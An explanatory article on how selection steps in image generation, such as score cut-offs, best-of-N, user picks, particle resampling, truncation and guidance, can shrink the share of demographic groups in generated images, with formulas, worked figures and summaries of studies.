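# How selecting and resampling generated images amplifies bias and reduces minority representation

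## How generated images are selected

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. One prompt can produce many different pictures, so people and companies often generate several and keep only some. They may choose using a numerical score, a cut-off, an automatic filter or personal taste, each of which is a selection criterion. If a criterion tends to rate pictures of one group of people lower, that group makes up a smaller share of the pictures kept than of the pictures generated, even if nobody was thinking about that group. This loss adds to any imbalance the generator picked up from its training data.

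### From random noise to a pool of candidates

Diffusion models and flow-matching models now dominate image generation, according to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026). Both start with an array of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, which a neural network reshapes over a series of steps, as described in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026). At each step, a diffusion model typically predicts the noise to remove, while a flow model predicts the direction and speed in which the numbers should move. The network also takes the prompt as input. It works on a compressed representation of the image, which a decoder then converts into pixels. Some recent generators need only one step because their developers trained them to imitate a slower model.

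An image generator's weights don't change between runs, so its outputs for a prompt vary because of random noise. A number called the seed determines the starting noise, and some samplers add more noise during generation. Running the generator with a new seed therefore draws a new image from a probability distribution. For the prompt "a photo of a doctor", that distribution gives some probability to images of women, some to images of older people, and so on. The candidate pool is all the images generated for a prompt before any are discarded. A group's share of the pool depends heavily on chance when the pool has four images, but is close to the group's underlying probability when it has ten thousand.

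### Points of selection

A threshold filter drops every image that fails a test or scores below a set line. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues note in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) that companies and researchers filter generated images for harmful content and poor quality. Filters also shape synthetic research data. For *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), the researcher generated passport photographs from descriptions covering 18 ancestry groups, then used a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text as input) to compare each photograph with its description. Filtering removed photographs that missed the requested ancestry, age, gender or skin tone, as well as faces too similar to another in the set, which left 4,991 synthetic persons. Such a check is meant to keep groups correctly represented, but it can remove more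 photographs from one group if the generator renders that ancestry less reliably or the checking model recognises it less reliably.

The cut-off can also be relative. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) gathered real photographs to help train a scoring model and kept those with the top 10 percent of aesthetic scores. They applied the cut-off separately within each subject category because some categories, such as product photographs, tend to score lower. A single cut-off would have removed a disproportionate number of product photographs. Separate cut-offs gave every category the same selection rate, which is the fraction of its images that are kept. The same choice between one cut-off and several arises when the categories are groups of people.

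In best-of-N selection, the generator makes N images independently and the highest-scoring one is the output. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) stresses that the score plays no part during generation and that the generator is unchanged. Bucciarelli and colleagues tested N at two, four and six, because commercial services often return no more than four candidates per prompt. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, showed images picked from 64. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, made 100 images for each of 100 prompts by combining five starting noises with 20 variations in wording, such as the addition of "award-winning, professional", and kept the image that their own scoring model rated highest. Annotators preferred that image to a random one made from the plain prompt 71.4 percent of the time, which explains why the method is popular.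 When a candidate pool mixes several prompts in this way, the score is used to select among wordings as well as starting noises. Ma and colleagues also use the score to choose the generator. They take the model with the highest average score on a prompt, then select among its images.

Best-of-N uses most of its computing time on images that nobody will see. Resampling is meant to avoid this waste by selecting among images before they are finished. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that generates several images in parallel. At intervals, a scoring model rates the unfinished images, and the program draws a new set from them with probabilities that depend on the ratings. Highly rated images tend to be copied and the others dropped, and generation continues from the new set. Images that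 come from the same copy share part of their history, so four resampled outputs can be less varied than four separate runs. Singhal and colleagues make this criticism of a related method that copies only the single best state at each step.

Early ratings are also unreliable. In 40-step runs, Xu and colleagues found that scores were uniformly low up to about step 15 and reliably separated good images from bad ones only after step 30. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found that plain best-of-N matches or beats several methods that steer images during generation when both get the same running time, because repeated scoring is slow. Their own system makes many drafts using little compute, picks one and finishes only that one, so anyone who wants to know which people the selection removed has to save the rejected drafts.

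Users also select images. Midjourney, a commercial generator, produces a grid of four images for each prompt, and the user can request a larger version of a favourite. A group that appears in 5 percent of a generator's images is absent from roughly four grids in five, so the user cannot select it from those grids. In the web application that Kirstain and colleagues built, the user sees two images at a time. When the user rejects one, a new image replaces it and the preferred image stays.

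These choices can also become training data for later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, point out that JourneyDB, a public collection of Midjourney images, contains only pictures that users had enlarged. It omits the other three in each grid, so a developer who trains the next generator on such a collection is using images that users have already selected. Developers also use these choices to train scoring models. Ma and colleagues collected 331,955 Midjourney images and used the preferences that users had already expressed as training labels.

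### Changing what the generator draws

Every step above chooses among finished or unfinished images that the generator produced in the ordinary way. Two other interventions change how the generator samples images, so they can reduce variety without leaving discarded images as evidence.

One method of selection is to narrow the range of images a model samples. Truncation, common with an older design called the generative adversarial network, draws the random input from closer to its average, which tends to produce cleaner and more typical images. Diffusion models have a comparable control called the guidance scale. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the scale sets how far the program pushes in the direction of the difference. Kirstain and colleagues found that users usually preferred images made at a scale of 9 to images made at 3, but high scales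 did worse on a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. They suspect that strong guidance yields vivid pictures that people like but that differ from ordinary photographs. Choosing a setting because people like the results can therefore shift the whole distribution of images a model produces.

The other approach is optimisation towards a score. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning, which changes the generator's weights, from methods that act during generation and leave the weights alone. Xu and colleagues chose fine-tuning because generating many images and filtering them took too much computation for practical use. Their method uses the score to update the weights, so that a single attempt is more likely to score well. Abdel Magid and colleagues instead kept the weights fixed and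 adjusted the starting noise 100 times in whatever direction raised the score. Optimisation can turn a picture of one person into a picture of someone else, whereas best-of-N can only return a picture already in the pool, so evidence about optimisation does not carry over directly to selection.

### What the common criteria score

Many selection criteria are reward models, which are trained to score images for quality, appeal or how well they match the prompt. Six kinds of criteria recur in the research.

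| Criterion | What it learned from | What a high score is meant to indicate |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Images paired with captions | The image matches the prompt |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | People's ratings of single images | The image looks good, whatever the prompt was |
| PickScore | Users' choices between two images made for their own prompts | The writer of the prompt would prefer this image |
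| ImageReward | Annotators' rankings, after they rated prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness | Annotators would rank the image highly |
| HPS (Human Preference Score), several versions | Users' picks and annotators' comparisons | People would prefer the image for its looks and its match to the prompt |
| Vision-language model as judge | General training on images and text, sometimes with extra training in scoring | The image satisfies a question or instruction put in words |

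CLIP is a model that places images and texts in a common numerical space, and the CLIP score measures how close an image lies to its prompt. The aesthetics predictor is a linear model on top of CLIP. VQAScore uses a vision-language judge's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. Rawal and colleagues instead asked the judge for a mark from 1 to 10, which often produced ties. Several candidates shared the top mark on more than 80 percent of prompts, and at least 20 did on about 30 percent. Breaking a tie at random adds no bias, but the result still reflects the make-up of the tied group, so any bias in the marks remains.

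The human judgements behind these scores came from particular people following particular instructions. Mannering and colleagues note that Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, told users to click the image they "personally prefer", while the HPS datasets mixed personal aesthetic appeal with image quality and prompt match. ImageReward's annotators worked for a professional annotation company, and most had at least a college-level education. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues accepted only annotators who agreed with a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. They then trained only on the annotated pairs where confidence in the agreed answer exceeded 95 percent. Both measures make the labels more consistent, but they also remove raters with unusual tastes and images on which people disagree, so the resulting score reflects a consensus among a screened group.

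Even so, these scores are noisy. Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators agreed on about 65 percent of pairs, and ImageReward predicted annotators' preferences at almost the same rate. A criterion this noisy can still do harm, because random errors largely cancel over thousands of selections while a small, consistent bias towards one group remains. Direct tests of raters and scoring models are needed to establish whether the criteria have such a bias.

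### Training share, raw share and selected share

Suppose women appear in 30 percent of the pictures of doctors in a generator's training data, which is their training share. The generator then produces 1,000 candidate pictures for "a photo of a doctor", and 250 of them show women. Women's raw share, their proportion of the candidates, is 25 percent. A quality filter keeps 50 of the 250 pictures of women, a selection rate of 20 percent, and 225 of the 750 pictures of men, a rate of 30 percent. Women's selected share, their proportion of the pictures kept, is 50 out of 275, or about 18 percent.

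Women make up a smaller share of the final set than of the training data, but the filter caused only part of the drop. The generator lowered their share from 30 to 25 percent, and the filter lowered it further to 18 percent. Both drops are bias amplification, which means that an imbalance is larger after a step than before it, so the term means little unless the step is named. If the filter had kept 28 percent of each group, 70 women and 210 men would have remained, and women's share would have stayed at 25 percent. Women would still have made up less than half of the set, but only because of the earlier stages.

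Researchers who measure only the images a service delivers cannot tell these cases apart. They can show underrepresentation, meaning a share below a stated reference distribution such as census figures or equal shares, but the result depends on the reference they choose. To attribute a loss to selection, they also need the group's share of the images generated before selection.

### Perceived groups

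The women in this example are generated, not real. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) observe that a generated image has no gender identity to get wrong because it doesn't depict a real person, so only aspects such as perceived gender can be measured. The same holds for race and age. Any figure for a group's share of generated people therefore depends on the categories that a rater or software assigns to their faces. Dong and Wang accept such labels for measuring how women, or people seen as women, fare in aggregate. They object to treating the labels as facts about individuals, and they warn that the practice reinforces fixed ideas of what a man or a woman looks like.

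Software usually does the labelling. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared each generated image with averages computed from photographs of real people who had reported their own race and gender. They also tried using skin tone instead, but the estimates changed with the lighting. Other researchers use ready-made classifiers. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested several on 1,832 generated faces, counting a label as correct if it matched the group named in the prompt. The widely used FairFace was correct on race for 95.7 percent of faces and on gender for 99.7 percent, while DeepFace was correct for 87.7 and 92.7 percent. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) also reports near-perfect gender labels from FairFace on faces from eight generators, and found that FairFace's age errors were confined to neighbouring age bands.

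These figures probably overstate the classifiers' accuracy somewhat. A generator prompted for "a group of three Black women" may well produce faces that fit the category more plainly than the faces it produces when the prompt names no group. Small error rates can also greatly distort the measured share of a small group. If a group makes up 5 percent of a pool and the classifier mislabels 4 percent of faces in each direction, the measured share is nearly 9 percent. When the error rates are the same before and after selection, the errors shrink the measured change but do not reverse it. But if the classifier errs more often on blurred or distorted faces and the filter removes those faces, the measured share can change while the real mix stays the same.

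Some groups are not counted at all. The test of classifiers on 1,832 faces used four racial categories and left out Middle Eastern and Latino faces. Earlier studies had found that the software too often confused these faces with those of other groups. Most audits also record gender only as male or female. If a selection step removed most of the faces that viewers would place outside these categories, the reported shares might barely change.

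## What probability theory predicts about selection by score

The arithmetic in the example of the doctors applies to any group and any criterion. Let p be a group's raw share, a the selection rate for its images, and b the selection rate for everyone else's. Out of 100 candidates, 100p show the group, and the criterion keeps 100pa of them along with 100(1 − p)b of the rest. Therefore:

selected share = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

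The formula is easier to read in odds, the number of images that show the group divided by the number that don't. Selection multiplies these odds by a/b. The filter for the doctors kept 20 percent of the images of women and 30 percent of the images of men, so a/b was two thirds. The odds for women therefore fell from 1/3 in the pool to 2/9 in the selected set.

If a equals b, the group's share stays the same on average, however few images are kept. If a is smaller than b, the share falls. The ratio a/b does not depend on the group's size, so a minority loses share only if the criterion keeps its images less often, and a majority can lose share in the same way.

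All of this follows from arithmetic and holds for every selection step. Predicting a and b is harder because it requires assumptions about how scores vary within each group and about the rule for choosing images from their scores.

### A cut-off on normally distributed scores

Suppose images of one group make up 10 percent of the candidate pool. Scores for all other images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for the group's images are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation but a mean of −0.5. The two distributions overlap heavily, so a random image of the group outscores a random image of someone else 36 percent of the time.

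A filter that keeps scores above 1 passes 15.9 percent of the other images and 6.7 percent of the group's, so the group's share falls from 10 to about 4.5 percent. Raising the cut-off to 2 lowers the selection rates to 2.3 and 0.6 percent, and the group's share to about 2.9 percent. The criterion and the gap in average scores are the same in both cases, but the stricter cut-off reduces the group's share more because the normal curve falls proportionally faster towards its end. A shift of half a standard deviation therefore lowers the selection rate by a larger proportion there than near the middle.

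| Cut-off | Selection rate for other images | Group's selected share if its mean is 0.5 lower | Group's selected share if means are equal but its spread is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 8.4% | 10.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 16% | 4.5% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.9% | 0.7% |

In the last column, both groups have a mean score of 0, but the smaller group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1, as might happen if a generator draws that group in fewer different ways. Fewer of its images therefore score very badly or very well. At a cut-off of 2, its share again falls to about 2.9 percent. At a cut-off of −1, which removes only the worst images, its share rises slightly. An auditor who compared only the two averages would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the filter was harmless.

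A group loses share because it scores lower, not because it is a minority. If the group sizes are reversed so that the lower-scoring group makes up 90 percent of the pool, a cut-off of 1 reduces its share to 79 percent and raises the minority's from 10 to 21 percent, which makes the selected set more balanced than the pool. A developer can remove the effect by using separate cut-offs for each group, as Ma and colleagues did for subject categories, or can choose weights that raise a group's share.

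A single score cut-off applied across several prompts can change each group's share of the images even when it keeps all groups at the same rate within each prompt. For example, a filter might be applied to 100 images of nurses, 80 of them women, and 100 images of engineers, 20 of them women. If it keeps 10 percent of the nurses and 30 percent of the engineers, at the same rates for women and men, 14 women and 26 men remain. Women's share falls from 50 to 35 percent because the filter keeps a larger fraction of the engineers, who are mostly men. Picking the best image separately for each prompt would avoid this.

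### Choosing one image out of K

A person who picks a favourite from a grid applies no cut-off and may pick a different image on another day. Ferbach and colleagues model this with a softmax rule, in which the user sees K independent images and picks one, with each image's probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its score. An image that scores 0.5 lower than another is about 0.61 times as likely to be picked, so a user choosing between the two picks it 38 percent of the time. Score gaps on this scale determine the odds of being picked, so a gap of 0.5 is not the same as half a standard deviation.

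Suppose every image of the 10 percent group scores exactly 0.5 lower than every other image. With K = 2, both images show the group in 1 percent of pairs, so an image of the group is certain to be chosen. Another 18 percent of pairs are mixed, and the group's image is chosen in 38 percent of those. The group's share of selected images is therefore 1 percent plus 38 percent of 18 percent, or about 7.8 percent. With K = 4 the share is 7.0 percent, and it approaches 6.3 percent as K grows.

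Small grids limit the loss because the user often has no choice between groups. In 82 percent of pairs and 66 percent of grids of four, all the images belong to the same group, so the user's preference cannot change which group is chosen. Ferbach and colleagues show more generally that choosing from K images can multiply the probability of any one image by at most K.

The 6.3 percent limit comes from the basic formula with weights in place of selection rates: 0.1 × 0.61 / (0.1 × 0.61 + 0.9 × 1). More generally, if p(x) is the probability that the generator produces image x, then for large K the chosen images follow a distribution proportional to p(x)exp(r(x)), called the reward-tilted distribution. High-scoring images become more common and low-scoring ones rarer, but every image the generator could produce remains possible. Ferbach and colleagues start from this distribution to study what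 happens when a model trains on the chosen images and the cycle repeats.

The reward-tilted distribution also gives the highest average score a developer can reach while staying within a fixed distance of the original distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses this fact to justify deliberately having a program, instead of a person, make the softmax choice. The program divides the scores by a temperature before taking the exponential. A high temperature makes the choice nearly random, and a temperature near zero makes the program nearly always select the top score. At a fixed temperature, the difference between the distribution of selected images and the reward-tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/K, although it starts larger when the weights are very uneven.

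Singhal and colleagues write the same idea with a strength λ that multiplies the score, so the target is proportional to p(x)exp(λr(x)). Their main image experiments set λ to 10 and used ImageReward, whose scores they describe as lying between −2 and 2. At that strength, a group that makes up 10 percent of images would shrink to 3.9 percent in the limit if it always scored 0.1 lower than the rest, and to less than 0.1 percent if it scored 0.5 lower. These figures are calculated from the formula, as the experiments did not count people. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) demonstrates the same shift on a symmetric toy distribution with a score that favours points near the centre. Negligible steering left the distribution unchanged, but as the steering became stronger, probability moved steadily to the peak nearer the centre.

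Real scores vary within groups, so the weights in the formula become averages of exp(λr) over each group's images. For two normal distributions with equal spread and λ = 1, a gap of 0.5 in the means still gives the group a 6.3 percent share. The group's share can also fall when the means are equal. If its standard deviation is 0.8 and everyone else's is 1, its share falls to 8.5 percent at λ = 1 and 5.1 percent at λ = 2, because the exponential gives extra weight to very high scores, which the group rarely gets.

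### Keeping only the highest score

Strict best-of-N always selects the highest-scoring image. If every image of the group scored 0.5 lower and scores varied in no other way, an image of the group would be selected only when all N candidates showed the group. A raw share of 10 percent would fall to 1 percent at N = 2 and 0.01 percent at N = 4, compared with 7.8 and 7.0 percent under the softmax rule. A gap of 0.001 would have the same effect, because strict best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

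Variation within the groups weakens this effect. Let F be the fraction of the generator's images that score below a given image. That image is selected from a pool of N only if the other N − 1 images, drawn independently, all score lower, which happens with probability F^(N−1). Because the image can occupy any of the N places in the pool, selection multiplies its probability by N × F^(N−1). At N = 4, an image with a median score becomes half as likely as it would be without selection, while an image at the very top becomes four times as likely.

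With the normal scores from the cut-off example, where the group's mean is half a standard deviation lower, the 10 percent group's share changes as follows:

| Number of candidates N | Selected share under strict best-of-N |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 5.9% |
| 16 | 4.1% |
| 64 | 3.1% |

With strict selection, the share keeps falling towards zero as the number of candidates, N, grows. A larger N works like a higher cut-off, because the winner comes from further along the upper end of the distribution. With a softmax choice at λ = 1 on the same scores, the share levels off at 6.3 percent.

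Selection by score can also make rare images more common. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* includes an example with three possible outputs, where the rarest has a probability of 5 percent and by far the highest score. Strict best-of-4 selects that output whenever it appears, so it is chosen 18.5 percent of the time. With 50 candidates, it is chosen 92 percent of the time.

Best-of-N rarely matches the reward-tilted distribution exactly, although researchers often use it as a low-compute way to sample from that distribution. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for a single output, the two coincide only when scores are concentrated just below a maximum and thin out exponentially beneath it. In that case, strict best-of-N is equivalent to tilting with a strength proportional to N − 1. Normally distributed scores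 do not meet this condition. The paper also proves that the two methods become close for long sequences of text, but this result requires the number of candidates to grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. It gives no reason to expect a match for a grid of four pictures, so a forecast of a group's share has to use the selection rule that the system applies.

### Resampling while the images are unfinished

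Resampling, which copies promising unfinished images and drops weak ones, applies softmax repeatedly during generation. Singhal and colleagues call each parallel run a particle. At each checkpoint, the generator predicts each particle's finished image, and the scoring model rates the prediction. The program turns each rating into a positive weight using the exponential function and scales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then fills each place in the new set by choosing an old particle with a probability equal to its weight. Fresh noise makes the copies diverge before the next checkpoint.

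The weights can reflect the rise in a particle's score since the last checkpoint or its highest score so far. In both cases, Singhal and colleagues define them so that their product over the whole run equals exp(λr) for the finished image. With a very large number of particles, the outputs then follow the reward-tilted distribution, and the formula above gives a group's expected share. Their main image experiments used only four particles and 100 denoising steps, with checkpoints at 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 steps from the end. They also took their headline results from the highest-scoring of the four final images, which adds a strict best-of-4 choice to the resampling. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) uses similar copying and pruning while training an image generator, so the method can also change a model's parameters.

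The effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures how many particles are really contributing. For four particles, it is 4 if their weights are equal and 1 if one particle holds all the weight. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The effective sample size is about 1.08, and there is an 85 percent chance that all four new particles are copies of the first.

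Singhal and colleagues measured variety as the average distance between images in CLIP's numerical space. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used open generator, four independent images had an average distance of 0.32. Resampling reduced this to 0.22 at a strength of 2 and 0.11 at a strength of 10. The prompts mostly described objects, and CLIP distance covers every kind of visual difference, so these figures do not show how the mix of people would change.

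### How a neutral score can still make a batch uniform

Some of this loss would occur even if the scoring model gave every particle the same rating. Each of the four new places would then copy each old particle with a probability of one quarter, so each group's expected share, meaning its average over many batches, would stay the same.

Within a batch, though, the draw removes variety. In multinomial resampling, the simplest method, the program fills each place independently, like rolling a four-sided die four times. Any given particle has a 32 percent chance of receiving no copies. If one of the four particles shows a member of a minority and copies keep the perceived group of the original, that group is gone after three neutral resamplings in 55 percent of batches and fills all four places in about 7 percent. Averaged over all batches, the group's share remains 25 percent.

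The diversity index, the chance that two randomly chosen images show people of different perceived groups, measures the loss of variety. In a batch of four, two places in the new batch copy the same particle with a probability of one quarter, and they then show the same group. Each resampling therefore multiplies the expected index by three quarters, and three resamplings reduce it to about 42 percent of its starting value. If a group makes up 10 percent of what the generator produces, two independent images differ 18 percent of the time, but two images from a batch resampled three times differ only 7.6 percent of the time. With N particles, each resampling multiplies the expected index by 1 − 1/N, so larger batches lose variety more slowly.

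This is an extreme case, because fresh noise may still change the person after an early checkpoint. Singhal and colleagues found that images descended from the same particle could differ visibly, and that they varied more with 200 denoising steps than with 100. Copies have less opportunity to diverge when resampling happens later.

Systematic resampling avoids the purely random part of the loss. It lays the weights end to end as segments of a line of length 1. With four particles, the program places four pointers a quarter apart, using one random number to position the whole set. It then copies the particle whose segment each pointer lands on. If the weights are equal, every segment contains exactly one pointer, so every particle survives. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues chose the method partly for this reason in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025).

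Systematic resampling does not remove the bias that the score introduces, because a particle's expected number of copies is the same as under multinomial resampling. If one of four particles scores 0.5 lower than the others and λ = 1, multinomial resampling drops it 48 percent of the time and systematic resampling 33 percent. Under both methods it receives 0.67 copies on average, instead of the 1 it would receive if all scores were equal.

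Systematic resampling can also fail when the weights are very uneven. Skreta and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion XL, a larger open generator, using weights that corrected errors introduced by guidance, rather than weights from a reward model. The weights varied so widely that the images within even a large batch were nearly identical. One remedy was to run a whole batch of 64 for each image they wanted. The other was to shrink the weights and resample only during part of the run, which gave roughly 16 distinct images from a batch of 1,024.

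A program can also check the effective sample size and resample only when it falls below a threshold, often half the number of particles. Under that rule, a neutral score never triggers resampling, so no variety is lost. The rule printed in Singhal and colleagues' appendix does the opposite, skipping resampling when the effective sample size is below half the number of particles. With multinomial draws, that version would resample whenever the weights were equal and lose variety for no benefit. Anyone estimating the effect of a particular system needs to know these details of its code and which scoring model it uses.

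### Where real scores may depart from these assumptions

The percentages for strict cut-offs and large N depend on the few images with the very highest scores, where a normal curve may fit badly. Suppose the score has a maximum, which 2 percent of the group's images and 4 percent of other images reach, and the program breaks ties at random. If the group makes up 10 percent of all images, its share of the selected images settles at 5.3 percent as N grows, instead of falling to zero. Checking the upper end of the distribution directly is safer than assuming a normal curve, and a few thousand scored images would be enough to do it.

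Assuming a single score gap for each group is also a simplification. Abdel Magid and colleagues report that reward models score demographic groups differently, and Mannering and colleagues report that the models' scores rise with facial attractiveness, so the gap can depend on which faces a generator draws. It may also depend on the prompt. If a group scores 0.5 lower on one prompt and 0.5 higher on another, its share in the softmax limit changes from 10 percent to 6.3 percent on the first and 15.5 percent on the second. The average across the two prompts is about 11 percent, which would hide both changes.

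The softmax rule assumes that all users share one set of scores. Real users disagree, and their preferences can cancel out. If half of them rate a group's images 0.5 lower and half rate them 0.5 higher, choices between two images leave the group's share at 10 percent. A reward model trained on choices from only one half would lack this balance. The candidates may also not be independent, for instance when several come from the same starting noise with slightly different wording, and the pool then offers less choice than its size suggests.

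Resampling also assumes that the score of an unfinished sample is informative about the finished one. Christie, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Intermediate Rewards for SMC-based Guidance in Masked Discrete Diffusion*, tested this on artificial sequence-design problems modelled on biology, where they could calculate the relevant probabilities exactly. Their generator filled in hidden symbols, and a quick guess at the missing ones often produced an invalid sequence. Resampling with 16 particles did about as well as best-of-16, or worse, when invalid guesses received no informative score, but the quick guesses worked well when the score remained informative for invalid ones. Giannone and colleagues found a related problem in language models doing mathematics, where the scoring model was overconfident about partial solutions and the program discarded promising ones too early.

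Neither experiment involved pictures of people, but Xu and colleagues' finding that early image scores are unreliable suggests that the same problem could arise with them. If early scores are only noisy, the program copies and drops particles almost at random, which makes batches more uniform without favouring any group on average. If early scores favour one group, the others can disappear before any faces are finished. Predictions based on a score gap measured on finished images would then be wrong.

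## Experiments on truncation and guidance

Truncation and guidance can lower a group's share before anyone selects an image.

### How truncation works

StyleGAN2, a generator best known for realistic faces, converts its random input into a second list of numbers, w, and builds the picture from that list. To truncate, the program first works out the average of w over many random inputs, written w̄. It then moves each new w part of the way back towards that average:

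w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Truncation has no effect at ψ = 1, and at ψ = 0 every image shows the same average face. *TopP&R* (2023) explains that a lower ψ gives cleaner images because unusual inputs tend to produce visible flaws. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers* (2023) gives 0.5 as a typical setting.

Setting ψ to 0.5 halves every face's distance from the average, which matters most for groups far from it. Suppose viewers perceive a face as belonging to a minority whenever one normally distributed feature exceeds a threshold, and 4 percent of faces exceed it. The threshold then lies 1.75 standard deviations above the average. With ψ = 0.75, a face must start 2.33 standard deviations above the average to stay beyond the threshold, and only 1 percent do. With ψ = 0.5, it must start 3.5 standard deviations above, and about one face in 4,000 does. A group that made up half of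 the output would keep its share, because its threshold would lie at the average. Real faces vary in more complicated ways, but the example shows how a moderate setting can almost erase a small group.

### Truncation and perceived race

The main experiment on this question, in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022), predates the dominance of diffusion models. It used StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 designed for limited training data. One generator was trained on FFHQ, a standard set of 70,000 face photographs from Flickr. In a random sample of 1,000 of these photographs, crowd workers labelled 69 percent of the faces white, 4 percent Black and 27 percent neither. Three more generators were each trained on 12,000 photographs from the FairFace collection, in which 80, 50 or 20 percent of the people were Black and the rest white.

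Without truncation, the generators preserved the racial shares of their training data. Among generated faces that workers labelled Black or white, the Black share was 78.4, 51.3 and 20.7 percent for the three FairFace mixes, with margins of error of 3 to 4 points. For FFHQ it was 5.7 percent, compared with about 5.5 percent in the training photographs.

Under truncation at ψ = 0.5, the share of the FFHQ generator's faces that crowd workers labelled Black fell from 4 to 0 percent, while the white share rose. To test more settings, Maluleke and colleagues trained a classifier that was 84 percent accurate and ran it on 10,000 images at each of 11 truncation levels. The racial imbalance grew as truncation increased. When the generator was trained on 80 percent Black faces, truncation instead increased the share of faces classified as Black. Truncation therefore favoured whichever group dominated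 the training data, and a balanced training set reduced this effect.

Raters saw pairs of images, one made at ψ = 0.5 and one untruncated, and judged the untruncated image more likely to be fake in 58.7 percent of comparisons. A developer who set ψ by asking people which faces looked better would therefore have chosen the setting that removed Black faces.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard automatic measure, revealed little about racial composition. It compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower values are better. The three FairFace generators scored 5.60, 5.63 and 5.68, although one produced mostly white faces and another mostly Black faces. Each generator was compared with its own training set, so one that faithfully copied an unbalanced set could still score well. This is an example of a wider weakness in aggregate quality measures. FID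 does respond to the loss of variety. In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers*, truncation at 0.5 raised it from about 37 to about 81. A developer could still disregard the higher score if the faces looked better.

### Why an earlier study found losses without truncation

Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) found in *Imperfect ImaGANation* that generators could worsen the demographic imbalance in their training data even without truncation. They collected 17,245 headshots of engineering professors at US universities and trained two generators on them: DCGAN, an early and popular design, and the more advanced ProGAN. Crowd workers judged 20 percent of the real headshots to have mostly feminine features and 24 percent to show non-white skin. In DCGAN's output, these shares fell to 6.67 and 1.33 percent. In ProGAN's output, the non-white share fell to 11.33 percent, but there was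 no clear collapse in the share with mostly feminine features.

Jain and colleagues blame mode collapse, a common failure in this family of generators. The generator learns only through feedback from a second network, which is trained to tell generated images from real ones. Rare kinds of face seldom appear during training, so the generator gets little feedback on them and may stop producing them.

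Differences in design and training could explain why the two studies' results conflict. Maluleke and colleagues used a later architecture and showed each generator 25 million images during training, or about 2,000 passes through a set of 12,000. Jain and colleagues trained for 50 passes. DCGAN, the weaker of their two generators, also lost more than ProGAN, as one would expect if better training reduces mode collapse.

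Measurement probably explains some of the gap too. The workers judged only 150 images from each generator, so the 1.33 percent figure represents two faces. The significance tests reported for DCGAN imply that the real comparison set contained 50 headshots. In a larger check, Jain and colleagues ran Microsoft's commercial face classifier on thousands of images and found a smaller drop for DCGAN, from 16.5 to 11.8 percent female. Workers also agreed less about DCGAN's female and non-white faces, which suggests that poor image quality made some of them hard to label. In the other study, the margins of error were wide enough to hide a modest loss, and for FFHQ the Black share could have fallen by a quarter undetected.

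A generator can therefore produce a group less often than the group appears in its training data, but the gap need not be large if the generator is well trained. Truncation then acts on the mix the generator has learned, and any later model trained on the truncated images would learn from the resulting mix.

### Why guidance favours typical images

Guidance amplifies the difference that the prompt makes to a diffusion model's predictions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, write the intended result as a distribution proportional to

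p(x) × p(y|x)^w

Here p(x) is the probability of image x without a prompt, p(y|x) is the model's own estimate of how strongly the image indicates prompt y, and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the formula gives the model's ordinary output for the prompt. As w rises above 1, images that only weakly indicate the prompt become rare. The formula has the same form as the reward-tilted distribution, with log p(y|x) as the score.

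Raising the guidance scale w therefore amplifies small differences in how well images match the prompt. Suppose women make up 25 percent of images of doctors at w = 1, and each image of a woman indicates "doctor" 0.9 times as strongly as each image of a man. Raising w to 7.5 multiplies women's odds by 0.9^6.5, or about one half, and their share falls to 14 percent. Kim and colleagues prove that the intended distribution keeps the same group shares at every scale if the match values have the same distribution in every group.

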